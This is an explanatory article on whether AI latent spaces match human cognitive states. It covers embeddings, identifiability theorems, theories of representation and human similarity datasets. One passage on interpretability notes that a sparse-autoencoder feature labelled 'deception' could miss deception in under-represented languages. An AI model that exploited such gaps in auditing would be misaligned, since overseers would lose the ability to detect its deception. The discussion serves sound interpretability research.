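# Do the latent spaces of AI models correspond to human cognitive states? How the claim can be tested

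## Latent spaces, cognitive states and the assumption that links them

A latent space is the space of internal vectors in which a trained AI model represents its inputs, or from which it generates its outputs. Each vector is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that serve as the coordinates of a point. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI often read such a space as a map of human thought, perception or feeling, and so treat two ideas whose points lie close together in the model as close together in the mind. Whether this reading is correct has to be tested empirically.

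### Vectors and distances

*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025) used a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a sentence of any length into a vector of 1,536 numbers. It compared sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" score about 0.75, while "Cinderella wears a ballgown" and "A carriage made of food" score about 0.25. The ballgown is therefore much closer to the rags than to the carriage in the latent space, but closer to the carriage in the story, where the gown and the carriage belong to neighbouring events and the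 rags to an earlier one.

Directions in a latent space can also carry meaning. In the best-known example, which Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) cite in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that meaningful attributes lie along straight directions. It holds in many cases, but not all.

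### What the vectors are in three kinds of system

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding text. From the final vector, it computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a language model's latent space as a family of spaces through which a text traces a path. To represent a sentence as a single vector, a researcher has to choose a layer and decide whether to use the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.

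The choice of layer can change the answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that represent emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it a message from a cheerful user who has taken some Tylenol, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the early layers, the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between the two messages. In the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context, the difference was large.

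A CLIP-style encoder, named after the model CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021, has two halves, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get nearby vectors and mismatched pairs get distant ones. The encoder turns an image or a sentence into a single vector but can't turn a vector back into an image, so researchers who want to generate images from CLIP vectors have to add another component. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), a method for synthesising images to which chosen brain regions should respond strongly, leaves the CLIP encoder unchanged and trains a separate network on top of it.

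An image generator turns a vector into a picture. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. Training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns a random code into a picture, a second is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Many current diffusion models do this on the compressed codes of a VAE and decode the result into a picture only at the end.

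One product can contain several latent spaces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) note in *Barycentric Guidance* that the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 use CLIP to encode the user's prompt, while the diffusion model generates the picture in its own latent space. A claim about "the latent space of Stable Diffusion" is ambiguous because it could refer to either space.

Language models and image generators are generative, so a researcher can move a vector and see how the output changes. With a CLIP-style encoder alone, the researcher can only compare vectors. Different training objectives also produce different geometries. Yu and colleagues point out that training a model to reconstruct images tends to produce a smooth space, where the midpoint between two codes decodes to a plausible intermediate image and distance has some perceptual meaning. Training a model to predict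 the next token puts no explicit constraint on distances.

### What a cognitive state is, and how anyone knows about it

As a working definition, a cognitive state is a condition of a person's mind at a given time, such as perceiving a dog, recalling a scene or feeling afraid. The literature has several definitions. *Human-Centric Cognitive State Recognition Using Physiological Signals* (2025), a review, describes cognitive states as mental conditions that influence how people perceive, think and decide. *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, which tries to connect neurons with cognition, finds no generally accepted definition and proposes defining a cognitive state as "a causally meaningful abstraction of a neuronal state".

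Researchers also disagree about whether cognitive states are discrete or continuous. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* reviews the evidence and finds that it favours neither view decisively. Studies of sustained attention, for example, describe people as switching between being "in the zone" and out of it, but also model attention as fluctuating continuously. A latent space is continuous by construction, so if some mental states are discrete, it will contain intermediate points that correspond to nothing in the person.

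Nobody observes a cognitive state directly, so researchers infer it from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists the ordinary ways of learning about a mind: a person's behaviour, facial expression, readouts of brain activity and introspection. People can introspect only on their own minds, so researchers have to rely on what they report.

The word "latent" means different things in psychology and AI. In psychology, as *Measuring the menu, not the food* explains, a latent variable cannot be observed, so researchers must always infer it from something else. An AI model's latent vectors are hidden only from its ordinary users, and a researcher who has the model can print every number. Most of the difficulty in comparing the two therefore lies on the human side.

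### The assumption at work

The interpretive assumption has three parts. The first is that points close together in the latent space represent similar mental states. The second is that a direction in the space represents a dimension along which mental states vary. The third is that movement through the space represents a change of mental state, as in a train of thought. Different studies rely on different combinations of these.

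Researchers looking for meaningful directions in latent spaces often study emotion. Psychologists often place emotions on two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Mannering and colleagues gave CLIP prompts such as "a portrait photo of a happy face", changing the emotion word each time, and extracted the two directions along which the resulting vectors varied most. These directions largely matched valence and arousal. The text encoders T5 and QwenVL showed no such structure, so learning from human language does not by itself produce it.

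Sofroniew and colleagues found the same two dimensions in Claude. Across 45 emotions that people had also rated, the first main direction correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66. They did not find this particularly surprising, because a simple embedding of the emotion words might show it too, and they warn that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those of human emotion. This match shows that the model has learned how people's emotion concepts relate to one another, such as fear to anger, but the correlation alone does not show whether the model is ever afraid.

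In *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space*, Toro-Hernández, Vieira Filho and Cabral-Carvalho (2026) embed a person's growing list of words after each new word and treat the sequence of vectors as the person's path through a space of meanings. The step from "dog" to "shark" should be longer than the step from "cat" to "dog", and they call the longer steps "semantic jumps". Among 76 Chilean participants who listed properties of things such as a tree or a duck, people with Parkinson's disease and people with a form of frontotemporal dementia took longer steps on average than healthy people.

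The groups do differ, and the measure registers it. The trouble is the step from there to the mind. Adding a word to a list of two probably shifts the vector more than adding one to a list of twenty, so people who list less may appear to jump further. Their entropy measure has a plainer version of the same problem. It sorts each person's steps into long and short at that person's own median and computes

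H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of long steps. About half of any set of numbers lies above its median, so p is close to one half and H close to 1 for nearly everyone: it is 0.92 for a list with three steps and exactly 1 for a list with ten, barring ties. The method then divides by the number of steps, and what remains is roughly one over the length of the list. Toro-Hernández and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of a disorganised or erratic search. On their formula, a short list would earn that description whatever words were in it.

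Nour and colleagues were more suspicious of the assumption. They collected narratives from 1,100 people who retold Cinderella or described a daily routine, and judged the raw embeddings an inadequate stand-in for how people organise a story, for the reason the rags and the ballgown illustrate. So they trained classifiers to convert each 1,536-number vector into a set of probabilities, one for each event in the story (8 for Cinderella, 11 for the routine). Distances in this smaller space predicted how long people paused between utterances, beyond what the raw distances explained. The effect was 0.30 for Cinderella and 0.12 for routines, both clearly above zero. This is a real test because pauses are evidence that does not come from the words themselves. But the space that passed it had been rebuilt around the known plot, and the model's original latent space did worse.

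Other work assumes a structure for human cognition without measuring it. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "concept space" that models human cognitive structures, assumes that each sentence traces a smooth curve through it, and uses a language model's embeddings "as proxies to study human cognition". If Γ is the rule that assigns a sentence its curve in the concept space, and Ψ the rule that assigns it a curve in the model, then Ψ∘Γ⁻¹ maps the human curve back to the sentence and then to the model's curve. This map, which the paper calls the canonical alignment, is mathematically sound provided that different sentences in the chosen domain have different human curves. But it exists for any model, even an untrained one, because it only pairs curves that come from the same sentence. Whether it preserves any structure, such as which thoughts are close to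 each other, is an open question, and answering it requires measurements of people.

In *UniCog*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) posit a "latent mind space" for language models. They start from a psychological account in which people form an internal state and then put it into words. By analogy, they suppose that a hidden vector, the "latent mind", lies behind each sentence a model writes. They let only 512 of the vector's 14,336 dimensions be active at a time, an idea borrowed from the specialised regions of the human brain. They studied how six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, solved mathematics problems that had been rewritten in various ways. Activity was strongest when the rewriting had removed a necessary condition, which they liken to the extra mental effort of a person facing an incomplete problem. Wrong solutions showed 1.1 to 2 times the activity of right ones,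 and favouring candidate answers with low activity raised a model's average accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points.

The signal is useful for picking answers but provides little evidence about minds. A model with half a billion parameters infers the vectors from the text that GPT-4o wrote, so they do not come from inside GPT-4o. The experiments compare models with answer keys and with one another, not with people working on the same problems, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset supplies true cognitive labels for the steps of complex mathematical reasoning. The word "mind" comes from an analogy that these experiments could not have refuted.

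### Why the labels matter

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI models, routinely depend on a version of the same assumption. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's vector as a combination of a few active "features" out of thousands or millions. Ronge and colleagues describe the hope that these features "map straightforwardly onto human concepts". They adopt two conditions for such a mapping: the feature must be reliably active when the concept occurs in the input, and changing the feature must change the corresponding concept in the output. There are far too many features to inspect by hand, so another language model usually labels them. It bases each label on samples of text on which the feature was active, so the label is evidence only about the first condition.

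A feature's label may not hold across languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian to examine features in Google's Gemma-3-27B whose labels named a topic or meaning. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version of a sentence up to four times as often as to an English rewording. Karne treats that figure as an upper bound, because the features were selected for responding to the English and Russian versions. Serbian also has two alphabets that convert into each other letter for letter, and the features missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. This comparison is free of the selection bias. Nothing in the labels indicated the difference. An auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception in a language that the model had seen less of in training.

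A label can also be wrong from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how a labelling model may give a fluent, confident name to words that merely tend to occur together, and how a second model, shown the same evidence, may approve the name even though no person would recognise the concept. Some internal properties may have no human name at all. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) separates identifying a representation from interpreting it, since researchers might reliably detect a property, measure it and alter it with predictable effects, yet still be unable to say what it means in human terms. If a latent space does not match human concepts, a tool that always returns a human word will hide the mismatch.

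To test the assumption, a researcher first states the claim, including how strong the correspondence is supposed to be, then chooses human data to stand in for the cognitive state and a measure for comparing those data with the model's vectors. If the match is good, the researcher next tries to rule out simpler explanations for it and tries the test on cases with known answers. The researcher then compares architectures, and finally changes the vectors to see whether people respond as predicted.

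## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The claim that latent spaces correspond to cognitive states is too vague for any result to contradict. A correspondence can be weak or strong, and people can easily mistake evidence of a weak correspondence for evidence of a strong one. The claim becomes testable once we specify how strong the correspondence is supposed to be.

### Five grades of correspondence

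Suppose people read short stories and report how afraid they feel, and a language model turns each story into a vector. The claim that the vectors correspond to the readers' states could mean any of the following.

| Grade | Claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A formula fitted on some stories can read the average reader's fear from the vectors of new stories | On new stories, the formula does no better than chance |
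| Grouping | Stories that people sort together form clusters in the latent space | People sort the stories by emotion, but the vectors cluster by setting |
| Distances | The more alike two stories feel to people, the closer their vectors | Readers reliably find a chase more like a fall than a quarrel, and the model places the chase nearer the quarrel |
| Dimensions | One axis of the space, picked out without using the ratings, tracks fear and nothing else | The axis rises just as much with violence that leaves readers calm |
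| Causal role | The axis does in the model what fear does in the reader | Raising the axis makes the model expect a character to flee, but frightened readers expect this no more than calm ones do |

A story has the same vector whether its reader loves horror or hates it, so the decoding claim can only concern an average reader, unless researchers compute the vector from each person's own words. The claim also has to name the type of formula in advance, because otherwise a researcher whose formula fails can always try a more flexible one.

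Information can be decoded from a network's hidden vectors even when those vectors do not group related items together. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two linear layers, where the first turns the input into a hidden vector and the second turns that vector into the output. Their example task was to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly although the hidden vectors, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. The output layer still recovers each item's place in the hierarchy from its vector, so decoding works, but items that belong together need not have nearby vectors. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they arranged the vectors of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted labels.

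Decoding can also succeed in only one direction. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) cites evidence that models' vectors predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict the vectors. Noise in brain recordings may account for part of this difference, but a model could also contain much that has no counterpart in the recorded activity.

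A single layer of a model can group items roughly as people do and still get the distances within the groups wrong. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and clustered the vectors that more than 40 language models assign to them. Agreement with the human categories, measured by adjusted mutual information (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical groupings), was about 0.55 at the models' best layers. They then tested whether the best examples of a category lie closest to its name, as "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The layers that grouped the items best did even worse on typicality than the input layer.

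How researchers obtain the vectors may explain some of this gap. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took vectors from Llama 3 70B with each concept in a suitable context, and these did predict human similarity judgements. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to people's (0.60 to 0.64). A model's answers can therefore match human judgements better than the distances between its vectors do.

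A model and people can place objects at similar distances from one another without using similar dimensions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people with VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. It used 4.7 million human choices from an odd-one-out task, in which a person picks the least similar of three items, and 20 million choices simulated from the network's vectors. These choices yielded 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human and network similarities between the 1,854 objects correlated at 0.55. A few pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even dimensions that looked alike differed when inspected. The network's animal dimension, for example, gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Most human dimensions concerned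 what an object is, whereas the network had many more that concerned how an object looks.

A correlation of 0.55 is low enough to allow many such differences, so this is not a pure case. Rotating a whole space about its centre is one, because it changes the coordinates without changing any distance between points.

Agreement also varies from one dimension to another, so a claim about dimensions should specify which ones. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) measured the disagreement between networks and the brains of five people along each of six main dimensions, relative to shuffled data. The disagreement was smallest for animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, at 0.39, and ranged from 0.52 to 0.72 for the others.

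A dimension of a model's latent space can closely match human ratings without affecting the model's output. Braun and colleagues point out that adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero leaves a network's output unchanged. A researcher could choose the incoming weights so that this neuron tracks people's fear ratings as closely as the inputs allow.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a less artificial case, Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe, which is a decoder trained on a model's internal vectors, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the vectors and computed the board from them. Researchers ruled this out by editing the vectors, which changed the model's moves as expected.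 To claim the same causal role for a cognitive state, they would also need to know what the state does in people, where they can't edit it so directly.

The higher grades don't always imply the lower ones either. If all distances match exactly, the same clustering method will produce matching groups. But a single matching dimension implies little about distances, because thousands of other dimensions may contribute to them.

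### Why training does not fix the axes

The claim about dimensions presupposes that a latent space has particular axes. For many models, the training objective doesn't determine which.

Take an image generator whose decoder g turns a code z, a list of d numbers, into an image g(z). In a typical VAE or GAN, the codes follow a standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. Its density is

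p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The density depends on nothing but this length. A rotation R changes neither lengths nor volumes, so the rotated code z′ = Rz has the same distribution as z. Now define a second decoder that first undoes the rotation, g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹z′). Then

g′(Rz) = g(R⁻¹Rz) = g(z).

The second generator produces the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of images can show which of the two sets of coordinates is right.

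Suppose a face generator has two coordinates, z₁ for the curve of the mouth and z₂ for the height of the eyebrows, and people's ratings of how happy a face looks depend on z₁ alone. The ratings then correlate with the first coordinate at 1 and with the second at 0. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and the ratings correlate with each at 0.71. A researcher using the original coordinates would report a pure happiness axis, while one using the rotated coordinates would report that the model mixes happiness with something else, although the faces are the same in both cases.

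A CLIP-style encoder has the same freedom. Let f(x) be the vector for an image and g(y) the vector for a text. Training depends only on the dot products between them. If Q is a rotation, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and rotating both encoders gives

(Qf(x))ᵀ(Qg(y)) = f(x)ᵀQᵀQg(y) = f(x)ᵀg(y).

Every dot product stays the same, and so does the training loss.

Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, observed this freedom in real models, which had nearly the same distances between vectors but unrelated coordinates. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with a version trained on other data and with two related models, SigLIP and FLAVA. For the same picture, the vectors of two such models had a cosine similarity near zero. After they subtracted each model's average vector and applied the best single rotation (which may include a reflection),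 the similarity rose to between 0.8 and 0.9. The rotation fitted on images alone also aligned the text vectors. They prove that a shared rotation must exist if the two models agree on the image–text similarities for a small, sufficiently varied set of examples.

A linear layer allows more than rotation. If W₁ produces the hidden vector and W₂ reads it, then for any invertible matrix Q

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

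Q may stretch the space as well as rotate it. Doubling one hidden coordinate and halving the weights applied to it changes the distances between hidden vectors but not the output. Braun and colleagues show that an extra requirement can remove much of this freedom. If the total weights must be as small as possible, for example, the hidden vectors are unique up to rotation and reflection, so the distances are fixed but the axes are not. If the hidden vectors and output weights must be as small as possible instead, the distances are also fixed, but generally at different values. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights favours the second kind of solution, while good performance on new data does not by itself favour either.

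### Identifiability theorems and what can restore the axes

An identifiability theorem states which properties of a hidden structure the data can determine. The best-known negative result for latent spaces is in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). A representation is disentangled if each coordinate follows one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or position. Suppose the code z has at least two coordinates, all statistically independent, so that p(z) is the product of the densities p(zᵢ). Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many one-to-one maps f leave the distribution of the codes unchanged but make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. Each f gives a second generative model with the same distribution of images. A method trained only on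 images can't distinguish the two models, and if its representation is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem also covers distributions other than the normal and transformations other than rotations, including some that change the distances between points. For example, suppose we turn each point of a two-dimensional normal distribution about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The distribution stays the same, but some neighbouring points move further apart. So in general, the distribution of images doesn't determine the distances between codes either.

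The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that favours some solutions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, concludes that learning disentangled factors requires some form of supervision or inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the biases of existing methods were enough by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the method did, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

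Some assumptions do restore unique axes. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that are not normally distributed, the factors can in general be recovered, apart from their order and scale. According to Locatello and colleagues, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this doesn't extend to nonlinear mixtures, and deep networks are nonlinear.

Sparsity, the requirement that most coordinates be zero for each item, can also fix the axes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one active coordinate each. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Neither is sparse, and the second has a negative coordinate. Mahner and colleagues required their dimensions to be both sparse and non-negative, and checked that the dimensions recurred across 32 runs from different random starts.

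Researchers can use known interventions as supervision. If the photographs in each pair differ only in whether the person smiles, the difference between their vectors gives the direction for smiling. Researchers know what this axis means from the start because the experiment defines it.

Architecture and training can favour certain axes too. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, so rotating a hidden layer generally changes what it computes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects matter in 12 language models. They matched each small region of a person's language areas to the model coordinate that best tracked its response to some sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. Randomly rotating the model's space lowered the average correlation from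 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, with a drop in all 12 models. Comparisons between models gave a similar result, 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after. The original axes therefore match slightly better than random ones, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better still. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) had already found above-chance agreement between the axes of image networks with different architectures and training data.

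Axes can be unique without being the ones people use. De Varda and colleagues distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that match an interpretable feature, and an axis can have one property without the other. For example, a sparse method may return the same 70 dimensions every time even if people use none of them.

Other theorems show when separately trained models should agree up to rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies encoders that learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one scene. In an idealised world, encoders for different kinds of data learn the same space up to one rotation each, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world and the best solution is unique apart from rotation. The averages and covariances of unpaired data can't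 identify the rotation between two such spaces, but in a space of k dimensions, k paired items can if their vectors span it. A person and a model should therefore respond to the same items when they are compared. If there are too few items to span the space, more than one rotation fits equally well. The items used to find the rotation can't also be independent evidence of a match.

### When a match counts as representation

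Researchers often go further and say that a latent space represents people's mental states. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so the evidence needed to test this claim depends on which account of representation is used.

Structural accounts hold that one thing represents another at least partly because the relations among its parts mirror those among the other's parts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, which each respond to a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity mirrors the layout of the surroundings. For latent spaces, such an account requires a mapping from vectors to cognitive states in which, for instance, closer vectors correspond to more similar states.

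The main objection is that a matching structure is too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised a version of it in 1928. If we pair 50 vectors with 50 feelings at random and call two vectors "related" whenever their feelings are similar, the relations among the vectors will match those among the feelings by definition. Requiring a natural relation such as cosine similarity prevents this, but a researcher who can choose among dozens of layers and several measures still has many chances to find a match by luck.

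Even a real match between a model's latent space and human cognitive states may be a side effect of another match. Williams discusses evidence that language models arrange colour words somewhat as people perceive the colours. But the models might be using only statistical patterns in how people write about colours, and those patterns mirror the colours. The same could be true of emotion words and feelings.

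Williams therefore adds two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations in question. For example, the slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on the match. Distances in a frog's neural activity might mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

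Training determines what counts as success for a model. A model trained to predict text succeeds when it correctly predicts what people write. If people stopped fearing spiders but kept writing about them as before, its predictions would be just as good, which suggests that it tracks the writing and not the fear. Further training on human ratings of its answers rewards responses that people prefer, so matching people's judgements could then directly improve its success. An image generator trained only to reproduce photographs is not comparably rewarded for matching what viewers feel.

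Informational accounts require less. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is the case if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable. On the weaker version, a vector carries information about fear if knowing the vector makes it more likely that the reader is afraid. Successful decoding is evidence of this. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as Othello-GPT illustrates, so Goldstein and Levinstein treat causal influence as a separate condition. They argue that language models meet the conditions of several leading theories for representing the world. Whether the models' latent spaces are laid out like human minds is a separate question.

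A third approach starts from scientific practice. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, contrasts accounts that base representation on similarity with accounts on which it also depends on what scientists do with a model. According to Mauricio Suárez's inferentialism, scientists must intend the model to stand for its target and must be able to use it to draw conclusions about the target. A latent space could then represent how people organise a story if researchers use it to predict, say, where speakers will pause, even if the brain contains nothing like it. The result would hold only for that use, so success in predicting pauses would not justify conclusions about what the speakers feel. Flórez Sánchez notes that sceptics also want evidence that the model's internal processing resembles the mind's.

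Under all three accounts, researchers can choose a weak claim, as long as they make it precise. The best defence against Newman's objection is to fix the relation, the mapping and the items before looking at the results. For example, researchers could claim, "In layer 30 of this model, the cosine similarities between these 200 stories predict how similar the stories feel to adult English readers at least as well as one reader's judgements predict another's." This claim concerns only distances, so rotating the latent space can't affect it, and a modest experiment could prove it wrong.

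## Choosing human data that stand in for a cognitive state

Only people's judgements of similarity can test a claim about how similar two stories feel, but a claim about cognitive states in general doesn't specify which human data to use. Researchers have compared latent spaces with similarity judgements, ratings, spoken narratives and recordings of brain activity, which all capture different things.

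Some of these data show how people respond to a stimulus, such as a photograph of a dog. Others concern states that can change while the stimulus stays the same, such as the viewer's mood, attention, memories of a childhood pet, or belief that the dog bites. Most of the evidence on latent spaces concerns responses to stimuli, and much of it comes from a simple task with photographs.

### The odd-one-out task and the THINGS data

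Picking the odd one out of three photographs amounts to choosing the most similar pair, with the third object providing a context. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Varying the third object at random shows how similar two things seem across many contexts.

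*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million of these choices, collected online from 12,340 people. Mahner and colleagues compared these human choices with those of VGG-16. The photographs show 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the nameable things of American English. Participants were not told what makes an object odd, and typically took under three seconds per choice. The team discarded about 15% of the choices because they came from people who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or gave inconsistent ages. The dataset covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible trios, but each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average.

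The choices can be turned into coordinates. In the method of Zheng and colleagues, each object i gets a vector xᵢ whose entries are all zero or positive. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors,

Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f xⱼ_f,

where f runs over the dimensions. The probability that a person pairs i with j and rejects k is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "small", and that a beetle has the vector (1.5, 1), a bison (2, 0) and an abacus (0, 1). The similarity is 3 for the beetle and bison, 1 for the beetle and abacus, and 0 for the bison and abacus. The formula predicts that 84% of people reject the abacus, 11% the bison and 4% the beetle.

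The real vectors are unknown at first, so an algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible while keeping a penalty, proportional to the sum of all the entries, small. The penalty pushes most entries towards zero. It also merges dimensions that nearly duplicate each other, because two identical dimensions contribute as much to the dot products as a single one multiplied by √2, but the single one adds about 29% less to the penalty. These two effects determine how many dimensions remain. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 and kept 49, of which a typical object used 14.

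Many of the dimensions are easy to name. Some track categories such as animals or food, others materials such as metal or wood, and others visual properties such as redness. They are fairly stable. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit from other random starting points, about 39 of the dimensions in one solution had a close counterpart (a correlation of at least 0.8) in another. The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data. The first fit, to 1.45 million choices, gave 49 dimensions, and the full dataset gave 66, partly because mixed dimensions, such as one that had combined "green" with "plant-related", split.

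The vectors predict new judgements well. Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every possible trio of 48 objects and refitted the model without any trio that contained two of them. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. The vectors predicted less consistently which members of a category people consider typical. The correlation was 0.67 for vehicles but −0.14 for animals, which is not distinguishable from zero. The dimensions therefore contain the information people use to choose between photographs, which is much less than they know about animals.

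Each object also has only one photograph in the task. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024) points out that the apple used to derive the dimensions might have been red, while an apple shown later in a brain scanner was green. The study therefore used a CLIP-style encoder to predict values for the other photographs. This makes sense for studying the brain, but comparing the predicted values with CLIP would partly mean comparing CLIP with itself.

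### How well anyone could predict the choices

People often disagree about which item in a trio is the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated it from 1,000 trios that about 30 people each had judged. They compared each person's answer with the majority vote of the others on the same trio, and the two agreed in 67.8% of cases. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

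Suppose 20 of 30 people reject the abacus, seven the bison and three the beetle. Whichever person we set aside, the majority of the other 29 still rejects the abacus. That majority correctly predicts 20 of the 30 answers, so the trio scores 67%. We leave each person out so that their own answer doesn't help form the majority that predicts it. But if 15 people reject one object and 15 another, removing any person gives the other side the majority, so every prediction is wrong and the trio scores zero. Zheng and colleagues had used a simpler method, averaging the share of people who gave the most popular answer, and got 67.3% on a smaller set of trios. The choice of method evidently makes little difference here.

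The 66-dimensional model predicts 64.1% of choices, about nine-tenths of the way from chance to the ceiling. But this ceiling applies only to models that give everyone the same answer. When the same people saw the same trio again 16 to 20 trials later, they repeated their choice 86% of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat the 86% as an upper bound, since people may have remembered their first answer. Much of the disagreement between people still seems to come from stable differences between them.

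### Other tasks and named attributes

Different similarity tasks can produce different maps of the same objects. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight tasks, each with 100 online participants. For photographs of natural objects, tasks that measure reaction times mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out captured both. The differences were smaller for more abstract stimuli. Instructions can also change what a task measures. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026), separate groups judged the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them.

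The choice of items matters too. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) applied the odd-one-out task to 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". Treating either these or the 66 object dimensions as the dimensions of the mind would be a mistake.

With ratings, the researcher chooses the dimensions first, and people then score words on them. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) use 48 experiential attributes that Fernandino and colleagues compiled in 2022. The attributes include vision, hand action and unpleasantness, and 1,743 people rated words on them from 0 to 6. The ratings cover 320 nouns, half of which name objects (food, vehicles, animals and tools) and half events (including social events, negative events and sounds). Each noun becomes a list of 48 numbers, which researchers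 can compare with a model's vector for the same noun.

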